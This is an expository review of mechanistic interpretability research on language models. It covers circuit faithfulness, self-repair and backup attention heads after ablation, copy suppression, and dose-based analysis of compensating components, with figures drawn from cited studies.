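Gao and Gao published an extensive example in November 2026, a circuit in Qwen3-4B. Heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the state at its label word. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. Later heads and MLP layers help turn the result into logits. About two dozen heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, push against the most recent label.

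Ablating any single reader reduced the margin by at most 0.09 points. Ablating twenty of them together reduced it by 0.74, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing. Gao and Gao attribute the large number of readers to the limited output of each head. No head directly adds more than 0.2 points to the margin, so if heads supply a margin of 1.3, at least seven must contribute. When Gao and Gao flipped the class, 14 heads produced half of the direct change and 46 produced 80%.

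They also tested whether a few heads could replace many. With rare-word labels such as "zorp", removing seventeen of the twenty reader heads caused a loss of 0.89 points. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced the loss only to 0.46, and multiplying it by eight made the loss worse. So the other heads must also carry information that these three lack.

To test the whole circuit, Gao and Gao left a set of named heads intact at the final position and replaced every other head's output there with its output from another prompt with the same pair of labels. The model processed the rest of the prompt normally, so the test covers how it reads the stored examples, not how it stores them. The table gives the margins derived from their results.

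| Heads kept, out of 1,152 | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels (such as "foo") |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of about that size | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 189 named heads | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| Random set of 189 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Gao and Gao summarise the result for 79 heads as about 60% of the margin. The figure is 59% for rare words and 49% for symbols with these replacement values, and 77% and 60% respectively with average outputs. Random sets do no better than keeping no heads, so the result depends on what the 79 heads do rather than on their number.

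Much of the missing margin is spread over the early layers. Replacing all unnamed heads in layers 0–19 reduced the margin by 0.29 points with rare-word labels and 0.16 with symbols. When Gao and Gao ablated the 640 heads in those layers one at a time, 636 of them changed the margin by less than 0.02. They describe the loss as the sum of about six hundred effects of a few thousandths each, which are too small for a search for individually important heads to find.

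The set of 189 adds 110 heads that Gao and Gao found when they used meaningful words as labels. These heads more than double the intact margin, so the omitted heads together lower it. Gao and Gao confirmed this by replacing the omitted heads in one group of layers at a time. The margin rose by 0.99 points for layers 20–27 and by 0.65 for layers 28–35 with rare-word labels, and fell by 0.17 for layers 0–19.

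This makes high recovery hard to interpret. Suppose some components add 10 points to an answer's score and others subtract 4, leaving 6. A circuit with only 6 of the 10 positive points and none of the negative ones recovers 100% of the score, though it lacks 40% of the positive contributions. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem in judging circuits. The 189 heads are enough to produce the behaviour, but they don't reproduce the intact model's balance of positive and negative contributions.

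Gao and Gao also traced where the readers' signal goes. They flipped the class of an example and patched the outputs of twenty readers from the flipped prompt into the original run. With rare-word labels, this produced 60% of the full change. Holding the inputs of the late attention heads fixed removed a quarter of this effect, and also holding those of the late MLP layers fixed removed another 39%. The remaining 36% went straight to the logits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same steps removed nothing, so its readers affect the answer without going through these later components. A patch on the late heads could therefore produce a substantial fraction of the full change in one model and almost none in another, even though both use readers.

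### Noising, denoising and sums

If open routes are the only cause of a partial effect, noising and denoising produce the same fraction of the full effect. Suppose site A contributes 5 of the 8 points in the Mary-and-John example and site B contributes 3, independently of each other. Denoising A raises the score from −4 to +1, and noising A lowers it from +4 to −1. Both changes are 62.5% of the full effect, and patching A and B together gives all 8 points.

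*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* states that the total effect always equals the effect of noising a component plus the effect of switching the whole input while holding that component at its corrupted value. The effect of denoising can replace the effect of noising in this sum only if the two are equal. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the difference between them is negligible when the model is close to linear between the clean and patched states.

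The second sign is that the joint effect of several components equals the sum of their separate effects. This comparison works only for components on parallel routes. If A acts entirely through B, patching either one may give a 50% effect, and patching both will give the same 50%, so adding the separate effects would count it twice. Path patching avoids this by measuring each component's direct effect.

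The score must also be one on which contributions add. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares joint and summed ablation effects for groups of heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The ratio of joint to summed effects was 0.963 for one form of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 for two others. But the paper measures these effects in KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. Ten heads that shift the logits equally in the same direction would have a ratio near ten, even if their contributions to the logits added exactly. A ratio near one on this scale suggests that the heads change different parts of the output.

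On a suitable scale, a mismatch between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects points to a different cause. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the Name Mover Heads of GPT-2 small together with their backups. This did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together, because the backups matter far more once the Name Mover Heads are gone.

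The in-context learning circuit only partly passes this test. Before adding the last twelve heads to the set of 79, Gao and Gao removed all unnamed heads in layers 22 and 23. Removing them together reduced performance with rare-word labels by 0.36 points, but the effects of removing each head separately, both helpful and harmful, summed to a reduction of only 0.01. Removing some heads improved performance when done alone, but not once the others were gone. Much of the reason no single head matters in this circuit is that many routes each carry a small share, but these heads also depend on one another.

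## Backup components that take over after an ablation

When components depend on one another, removing one can change what the others contribute. The score measured after an ablation reflects the resulting changes in all later layers. If some of those layers contribute more, the score may fall only slightly, even if the removed component contributed a lot in the intact model.

### Measuring self-repair

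Self-repair is the part of a component's lost direct effect that later changes in the network make up for. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compute it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect

The logit here is the correct next token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. They ablate it by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, which has almost no direct effect on this token. The direct effect therefore changes by about −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the direct effect.

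This figure is compensation minus damage, because heads often supply information that later components depend on, and an ablation can damage some of those components while others compensate. A repair of 0.3 may combine 0.5 points of compensation with 0.2 of damage. If the damage exceeds the compensation, the formula gives a negative number for a helpful head, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. The formula is of little use for components that have almost no direct effect to repair, such as the S-Inhibition Heads.

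### The first backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found eight Backup Name Mover Heads in 2022 when they removed the three Name Mover Heads while tracing the indirect object circuit. They warned that the structure a researcher finds in a model depends on which parts have been removed. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favors redundant components.

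A year later, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the model's top prediction. For each layer, they measured the direct effect on this logit, then how far the logit dropped when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

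To find out what had compensated, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effects of all the others. In their main example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Many late MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the top prediction, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

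When a middle layer was ablated, about 70% of the lost logit was restored. That figure combines two responses: backup components taking over, and MLP layers suppressing the logit less than they normally do. Attention accounted for a larger share of the compensation when the ablated layer was early, but by layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from the MLP layers. At that depth, most of the apparent takeover is reduced suppression. On average, compensation was incomplete for every layer after the thirteenth.

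McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why an ablation can't distinguish the two responses. One component outputs x, which normally equals the input u. A later component adds f, so the total output is x + f.

- **Erasure:** f is always −x. The output is 0 in the intact model, and still 0 if a researcher sets x to 0.
- **Takeover:** f is 0 while x equals u, and u otherwise. The output is u in the intact model, and still u if a researcher sets x to 0.

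The ablation has no effect in either case. The two cases can be distinguished by the later component's output before the ablation, which is −u in the first and 0 in the second.

These results don't explain why training would produce backups, since a model in normal use never loses a layer. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would favor robustness much as dropout does, but they did not test this.

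### Repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text, whereas earlier work had used whole layers and narrow sets of prompts. For most of their models, they used a million tokens from the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. Because a head is useful on only a few tokens, they looked at the 2% on which each head had its highest direct effect. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, across several model families and sizes.

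The amount of repair ranged from almost none on some tokens to more than the whole direct effect on others, where ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token did not predict the loss. An average such as "70% repaired" may therefore describe few of the individual cases.

Some of the repair needs no backup. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale factor proportional to the stream's length. Let S be this factor in the intact run and S′ the factor after the ablation. If a head in the last layer affects nothing but the final stream, then

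change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the direct effect

This follows because the new stream is the old stream plus the change in the head's output. Dividing by S′ instead of S multiplies both parts by S/S′, and subtracting the original logit gives the formula. A head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it usually shortens the stream. S′ is then smaller than S, so dividing by it makes everything that remains larger.

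Suppose the original logit is 10, the direct effect changes by −0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. Normalisation offsets 38% of the 0.5 loss, although no other component has changed its output. The effect is smaller on a logit difference because the rescaling acts on the gap between two logits. If the logit for "Mary" is 4 higher than the other, the same 2% adds only 0.08.

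The result also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda found that this repair averaged around 30% of the head's direct effect across many layers. They treat the number as a rough guide. The raw ratios were often enormous, so they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% before averaging. An average of 30% could mean that normalisation repairs 30% of the direct effect on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. They also describe the figure as possibly 30% of the *repair*, which is a different quantity. For the head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, and 30% of the repair is 0.09.

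The last MLP layer supplied part of the remaining repair, often through a few neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. In most of the models, the neurons that repaired most had usually been lowering the right token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out.

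### Removing two groups of heads together

Gong and colleagues measured how much the known backups in GPT-2 small matter. They used one indirect object template, on which the right name led by 2.57 points, and set the outputs of chosen heads to zero.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Mover Heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 Backup Name Mover Heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
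| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the backups lowers the lead by 0.30 points when the Name Mover Heads are present and by 1.02 points after those heads have been removed. Testing only one group would suggest that it accounts for little more than a tenth of the lead. A random set of eleven heads showed no such increase in effect.

The direct effects show where the repair comes from.

| Direct effect on the lead | Intact model | Name Mover Heads removed |
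|---|---|---|
| Name Mover Heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Measured lead | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24 points, or 89% of the lost direct effect. Even in this best-known example of backup heads, the backups gained 1.11 points, about half of the repair. The other heads gained slightly more, 1.17 points, mostly because together they stopped pushing against the right name. Head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover Head, was among those that gained most.

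To confirm that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the Name Mover Heads and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The lead fell by a further 0.57 points. This is less than the 1.11 points of direct effect the backups had gained, presumably because other components also responded to the second intervention.

The backups take over gradually. As Gong and colleagues turned down the Name Mover Heads in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose to 4%, 8%, 11% and then 15% above its original level. Even weakening a component can therefore trigger compensation. The backups' direct effect nearly tripled while their output grew by only 15%, so most of the change must be in the content of their output rather than its size.

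### Searching for unknown backups

In most models, nobody knows which heads are backups. Gong and colleagues propose a method to search for them, called conditional co-ablation, which starts from a set of heads the researcher already considers important.

1. Ablate each of the other heads alone in the intact model, and record how much the output changes.
2. Remove the important set, ablate each of the other heads again, and record how much further the output changes.
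3. Rank the heads by the second number minus the first.

A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, even if it matters a great deal. Heads that gained importance score high, so the ranking measures how each head interacts with the removed set.

The size of an output change is the average over prompts of

Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the probability-weighted average of the changes. A shift that affects all logits equally counts as zero, and changes to likely tokens count most. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so the search needs no labelled data.

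Gong and colleagues removed the three Name Mover Heads and checked where the eight known backups ranked among the remaining 141 heads. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. The method, which subtracts a head's effect before the removal from its effect afterward, scored 0.941. Using only the effect after the removal scored 0.758. In the intact model, ranking heads by their ablation effect scored 0.603, and the best gradient-based ranking scored 0.665.

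Despite a score of 0.941, the ranking has many errors near the top. Only four of the eight backups ranked in the top eight heads, and six in the top twenty. The ranking narrows the search, but a researcher would still have to test the candidates.

Several controls support the result:

- **The removed heads.** Out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the Name Mover Heads in damage to the task, size of output change and depth. Removing these instead gave an average score of about 0.40, so damage alone does not expose the backups.
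- **Normalisation.** Holding the scale factors at their intact values raised the score to 0.983, and the backups kept about 81% of their growth. Rescaling therefore explains little of their apparent takeover.
- **The list of backups.** Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the Name Mover Heads, which might favour a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues built a second list from the intact model alone, with five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. The method scored 0.983 on this list, and single ablations scored 0.444.

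They also tested whether adding the top eight heads to a circuit makes it a better explanation of the model. Without backups, the circuit's response to losing the Name Mover Heads differed from the full model's by 0.47 points. Adding the top eight heads reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50.

The evidence from other settings is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, using three prompt templates for each, and compared the ranking with how much each head contributed to the repair. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more that the method had selected. Removing those ten did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, but more damage than removing the next ten induction heads in only five.

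### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues also prove that a search of the intact model can fail completely. Their example has an important component, a backup b and an irrelevant component n. Let q be 1 while the important component is present and 0 after its removal, and let a be the activity of the backup, which is normally 1. The important component and the backup together contribute

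[q + (1 − q) × a] × w

to the output, where w is the contribution that the answer needs. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of a. Ablating b therefore changes nothing, and the output's gradient with respect to a is zero. The same is true of n, because it doesn't appear in the formula. If n also has an activity of 1, every score based on a component's own activity, gradient or ablation effect rates the two equally.

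Once q is 0, the bracket equals a. The backup supplies all of w, so ablating the backup removes w, while ablating n still changes nothing.

The proof applies only to scores that treat each component in isolation. Gong and colleagues' comparisons show that other information from the intact model can identify backups. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the Name Mover Heads scored 0.93. Ranking them by their attention to the right name scored 0.96, though this requires knowing in advance what a Name Mover Head does. In GPT-2 small, someone who knows which heads the backups might replace can therefore recognise the backups easily without any ablation, but showing that they do replace those heads requires an intervention.

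### A search that found no backup

Backup components don't take over after every ablation. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models predict whether a person or an inanimate cause comes next. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". They found a circuit for this in each model and ablated its 20 most important connections. Faithfulness fell below 0.1 in all four models, while ablating other sets of 20 connections did no comparable damage.

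Punzo and colleagues then deleted this core, and later the entire circuit, and reran the search each time on what was left. Neither search found a strong backup circuit. This fits the first result, because a strong backup would have kept faithfulness high when the core was gone. Weaker compensation is still possible.

The core's location may partly explain the difference from the indirect object task. The Backup Name Mover Heads are near the output and can use the same signals as the heads they replace, since those signals are still in the residual stream. In the animacy circuits, one of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input into the first MLP layer. Removing it can deprive later components of information that any backup would need. Rushing and Nanda likewise found self-repair mainly in later layers.

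### Overdetermination and preemption

Rushing and Nanda ask whether to describe a head as irrelevant or as important but replaceable when it has a large direct effect but removing it changes nothing. Philosophers face the same difficulty with the simple counterfactual account of causation, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Andreas and Günther point out in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* that an effect may occur even without one of its genuine causes, if another event would have been sufficient.

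Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies two standard examples to neural networks. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either would have shattered it. In preemption, Suzy's rock gets there first, so Billy's has nothing left to break. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered in both cases. But in the second, her rock broke the bottle and his did not. (Usage varies: according to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), "overdetermination" normally covers any cause that is not necessary for an effect to which it contributes. Suzy's throw would then qualify in both cases.)

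Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. The Name Mover Heads do most of the copying in the intact model, so something must keep the backups largely idle. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, that the earliest suitable one does it, and that its output signals to later heads that the job is done. In support, they gave the backups the earlier residual stream state that the Name Mover Heads normally receive, and the backups began to copy names. On general text, the backups sometimes copy names even when nothing has been ablated, so "backup" describes what these heads do in one task, and they may be ordinary name movers elsewhere. As evidence against their idea, Rushing and Nanda mention informal observations that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair.

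Overdetermination is harder to find. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. When several components push towards one answer, their contributions usually add up, so removing any of them has a measurable effect. Overdetermination requires something between the components and the score to saturate, for example when either of two neurons can drive a third to its maximum.

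The score can also saturate. For example, a count of changed answers can miss heads that each have a clear effect on the logit difference. Mueller similarly points out that circuit researchers often measure effects on a continuous scale but then keep only components above a threshold, which brings back the problems of yes-or-no causation.

### Contribution and dependence

A small ablation effect supports only the conclusion that, on the inputs tested, the behaviour did not depend on the component when the rest of the network could respond to the ablation. That may be all a researcher needs to know. For example, someone who wants to switch the behaviour off has learned that ablating this component alone won't do it.

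Finding out how the intact model produces its answer requires a different measurement. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the Name Mover Heads reduced the lead by 0.28 points, but these heads directly supplied 2.52 points, almost the entire lead. They are important to how the model works, even though it can easily do without them.

It is unclear how often this misleads a circuit search. Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic because a few components matter far more than the rest, so a search usually still finds them when repair hides part of their effect. They accept that this fails where repair is nearly complete, as it can be on narrow sets of prompts, and where the amount of repair varies so much between components that borderline ones fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. Mueller adds that the errors may be systematic. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly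 than others, searches based on single ablations will consistently miss the more redundant kinds.

In cases of preemption, Mueller expects such a search to find the active component and miss only its backup. This is true only if the backup takes over incompletely. If it replaces everything the active component contributed, ablating either component alone changes nothing, and the search misses both.

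Mueller recommends inserting a component's active value where it is normally absent, as well as removing it where it is present. For matched prompts, this means denoising as well as noising. Inserting the value works well for overdetermination, because each cause is sufficient alone. It is less reliable for backups, because a value saved from a clean run was produced while the backup was largely idle. In GPT-2 small, the eight backups directly contribute 0.57 points in the clean run and 1.68 after the Name Mover Heads are removed. A patch that uses their saved outputs would miss about two thirds of the direct effect they can have.

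## Opposing components that were active all along

An ablation can lower performance by less than the removed component's direct effect even if no backup compensates. A later component may have been counteracting the removed one in the intact model, and the ablation stops that counteraction too.

Suppose a component adds 4 points to an answer's score, and a later component responds to that output by subtracting 1.5 points. Together they contribute 2.5 points. If a researcher ablates the first component, the later one's contribution goes to 0, so the score falls by 2.5 points, not 4. Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of −2.5 − (−4) = 1.5 points, the same as if an idle backup had started to add 1.5 points. But a backup would still be adding 1.5 points after the ablation, whereas this pair contributes nothing.

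Weakening the first component in steps reveals more than removing it all at once. The table shows what the later component would contribute under three arrangements that each give a self-repair of 1.5 points.

| Output of the first component | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −1.5 | −1.125 | −0.75 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Backup that switches on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Backup that responds gradually | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.5 |

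Reducing the first component's output slightly distinguishes a gradual response, which begins immediately, from a switch, which doesn't respond until that component has lost much of its output. The counterweight and the gradual backup respond at the same rate, but they differ before the ablation, as they do in McGrath and colleagues' toy model. Removing only the later component also distinguishes them, because this raises the score by 1.5 points for the counterweight and doesn't change it for either backup.

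### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, does on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour a second "love", and suppressing it leaves more probability for "war". Ablating everything the head does except this suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

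Copy suppression is useful when the model runs normally, so there is no need to explain why training would produce components that serve only as backups. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 is enough to turn GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall. McDougall and colleagues don't claim that this effect on calibration is why such heads form.

Copy suppression also produces apparent repair, because there is less to suppress when the heads that copy a name are gone. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads on the indirect object task, the two Negative Name Mover Heads together accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads, by contrast, had no large negative effect in the intact model. They attend less to a name when the Name Mover Heads copy it, so the ablation made them copy more.

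McGrath and colleagues saw similar opposition in late MLP layers and described the compensation as roughly proportional to the lost direct effect. But they compared full ablations on different prompts, so their results don't show how a component responds when another is only weakened.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general is the release of responses already present in the intact model. They tested this on four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. The score was the average logit across spellings of the correct verdict minus the average across spellings of the incorrect one. For each model, they kept only the pairs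 in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two MLP neurons in each model as the core of the verdict. Setting these neurons to their values on the partner statement lowered the score, summed over both statements, by 52.7% to 56.6%, which they call the core's share of the total effect. But switching the whole input would reverse the sign of that sum, a reduction of 200%, so the core produces about 26% to 28% of the full effect on the scale of the recovery fraction.

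To compare interventions on the core, they put them all on one axis. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the prompt and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

If a is 6 and a′ is 2, the midpoint is 4 and the contrast is −4. Leaving the neuron at 6 is a dose of +1, setting it to 4 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 2 is a dose of −1. The untouched model is at +1 here, whereas in steering it is at 0. At a dose of 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it signals the opposite verdict.

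The standard ablations land at different points on this axis:

- **Zero ablation** sets v to 0, which is a dose of −2 in this example. It pushes the neuron twice as far past the midpoint as the partner statement does.
- **Mean ablation** lands near 0 on average if the reference prompts are balanced, but not for every pair. If the overall mean is 5, the dose is +0.5 for the pair above but +5 for a pair with activations of 4.2 and 3.8. Ahmad and colleagues measured doses as far as 5.1 from the midpoint.
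- **Resampling** from the same task gives a dose near +1 if the other prompt has the same verdict, and near −1 if it has the opposite one. An ablation may therefore change almost nothing or amount to a full swap, depending on the draw.

### The nested intervention and the affine law

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later units contribute at each dose. A unit here is an MLP neuron or a single direction in the output of a head or MLP layer. The measurement nests one intervention inside another:

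1. Run the prompt with the core set to the chosen dose, and record the score.
2. Run the partner statement with its core at the mirror-image value, equally far from the midpoint on the other side. Save the later unit's activation.
3. Repeat the first run, this time also replacing the later unit's activation with the saved one.
4. Subtract the new score from the first.

A positive result means the unit supports the right verdict at that dose, and a negative result means the unit opposes it. The core has the same value in both runs on the original prompt, so its effect cancels out. Components after the unit recompute their outputs, so the result also includes the effects that pass through them. Earlier studies of self-repair measured only direct effects, which exclude those that pass through later components.

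Ahmad and colleagues propose that, for doses between −1 and +1, each unit's contribution E follows an affine law, meaning a constant plus a slope times the dose:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant, own, is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict. It can differ between true and false statements, while the slope γ is the same for both. Units with a negative slope are counterweights, and units with a positive slope are relays, which pass on the core's signal.

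Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral, for example, has a constant and a slope of about −0.4 each. It lowers the score by about 0.8 points in the intact model, by about 0.4 at a dose of 0, and by almost nothing at −1. An ablation that sets the dose to 0 would therefore appear to trigger 0.4 points of compensation, even though the neuron still opposes the right verdict. Below −1, the neuron supports the right verdict, because the core now pushes towards the wrong verdict and the neuron still pushes against the core.

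Of 81 units downstream of the core, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. To test whether contributions changed linearly with dose, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model.

They also examined the weights and found that a unit's slope tends to be steeper the more closely the vector it reads matches the one the core writes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across models). This supports the idea that the coupling exists before any intervention. However, the match predicts the slope's size but not its sign, and it correlates about as well with the unit's effect in the intact model.

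### What the fits can establish

Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to this selected set. Compensating units without such recognisable words would be left out. The criterion that 68 of the 81 units met tests only whether the slope differs from zero, not how closely a unit follows a straight line. In a simpler fit, with one constant for both kinds of statement, the line explains only 7% of the variance for one of the 68.

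The steepest counterweight has a slope of −1.16 points in Qwen but only −0.03 in Llama, where the average score is almost 4 points. The counterweights found in Llama can therefore offset only a small part of the core's loss.

The evidence for the law covers only the range between the two natural activations. At stronger doses, most responses level off. Some of the most striking results come from these doses. For example, Qwen's strongest counterweight goes from −5.7 points, summed over both statements, to +8.7 at a dose of −7. At −1, the strongest dose within the natural range, it still opposes the right verdict by about 1 point.

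Even within the range, the test at half doses doesn't show that the relationship is linear, because those doses lie between the fitted ones and any smooth curve would predict the results reasonably well. A parabola through the three fitted points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, weighted by measurement precision. The results are evidence against a sharp switch, which would have left the contribution flat over part of the range.

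Ahmad and colleagues found that the final normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the main counterweight's contribution in each of three models. Rescaling also can't turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. But they swapped the core's value instead of deleting it, so there was no particular reason to expect the residual stream to shrink. They say the result doesn't carry over to deletion, where Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation played a much larger role.

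### The backup heads reconsidered

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, using the Name Mover Heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten other heads from the known circuit are in later layers, where they can respond to the core. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The other six are Name Mover Head 10.0 and five heads that Ahmad and colleagues class as backups.

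Heads 10.1 and 10.6, both known backups, had no measurable slope. The remaining exception, head 11.10, had a curved response because it receives the core's signal largely through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7 along with the core, the response of head 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. The count of seven depends on how they computed the partner values. When they computed them as in the true/false experiments, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

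From these results, they conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. The slopes support this in one sense, because these heads respond to modest changes in the Name Mover Heads' signal, whereas a switch would not. As Gong and colleagues turned the Name Mover Heads down, the backups' output grew steadily, which supports the conclusion in the same way.

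But a head can have a negative slope without opposing the answer. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the eight backups together already supported the right name in the intact model, so they resemble the gradual backup in the table more than the counterweight. Even the dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof would have a negative slope if the important component could be partly active. With that component at a fraction q of its normal strength, the backup supplies (1 − q) × w, which is zero in the intact model and rises linearly as q falls. Ahmad and colleagues' definition of a counterweight therefore includes some components that always support the answer, and support it more when the core weakens.

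### One mechanism or several

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is too noisy to have a single clear mechanistic explanation. Ahmad and colleagues reply that some of the noise comes from uncontrolled doses. With the same slope of −0.4, resampling would show no compensation when the dose happens to be +1 and 0.8 points when it happens to be −1.

This could explain part of the variation, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test it on the general text that Rushing and Nanda used. On that text, the neurons that compensated most differed from prompt to prompt, and a slope measured on one task doesn't show that a neuron responds the same way on others. Normalisation is not an opposing component either. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that a component that doesn't respond near the intact state and becomes active only under ablation would contradict their account, and that they have not ruled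 out such components outside their experiments.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured several mechanisms side by side. They ablated the heads that copy the right name in the indirect object task and split the resulting change exactly:

loss in the lead = lost direct effect − release − response of other components − normalisation

Release is the drop in the amount that copy-suppression heads subtract. In the intact GPT-2 XL, these heads subtracted 0.41 points. Ablating ten copying heads led to 0.97 points of repair, of which 0.32 came from release and 0.51 from other components, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation. When Gupta and colleagues ablated twenty or more heads, the other components supplied at least twice as much repair as release did.

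The 0.51 points are the net change across every other head and MLP layer, so they include not only backup activity but also any reduction in opposition from MLP neurons that opposed the answer all along. Counting those neurons, release could be larger than 0.32. But release would explain all the repair only if they made a large hidden contribution.

The balance also changes with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the same lost direct effect of 0.5 points.

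| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression in the intact model | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |
| As a share of the right name's lead | 25% | 5% |
| Share of the lost direct effect offset by release | about 73% | just over 10% |
| Final change in the lead | +0.05 points | −0.38 points |

In the small model, the ablation slightly improves the score, mostly because it releases so much suppression. In a separate comparison, other attention heads offset about 80% of what remained after release in the small model but only about 9% in the large one.

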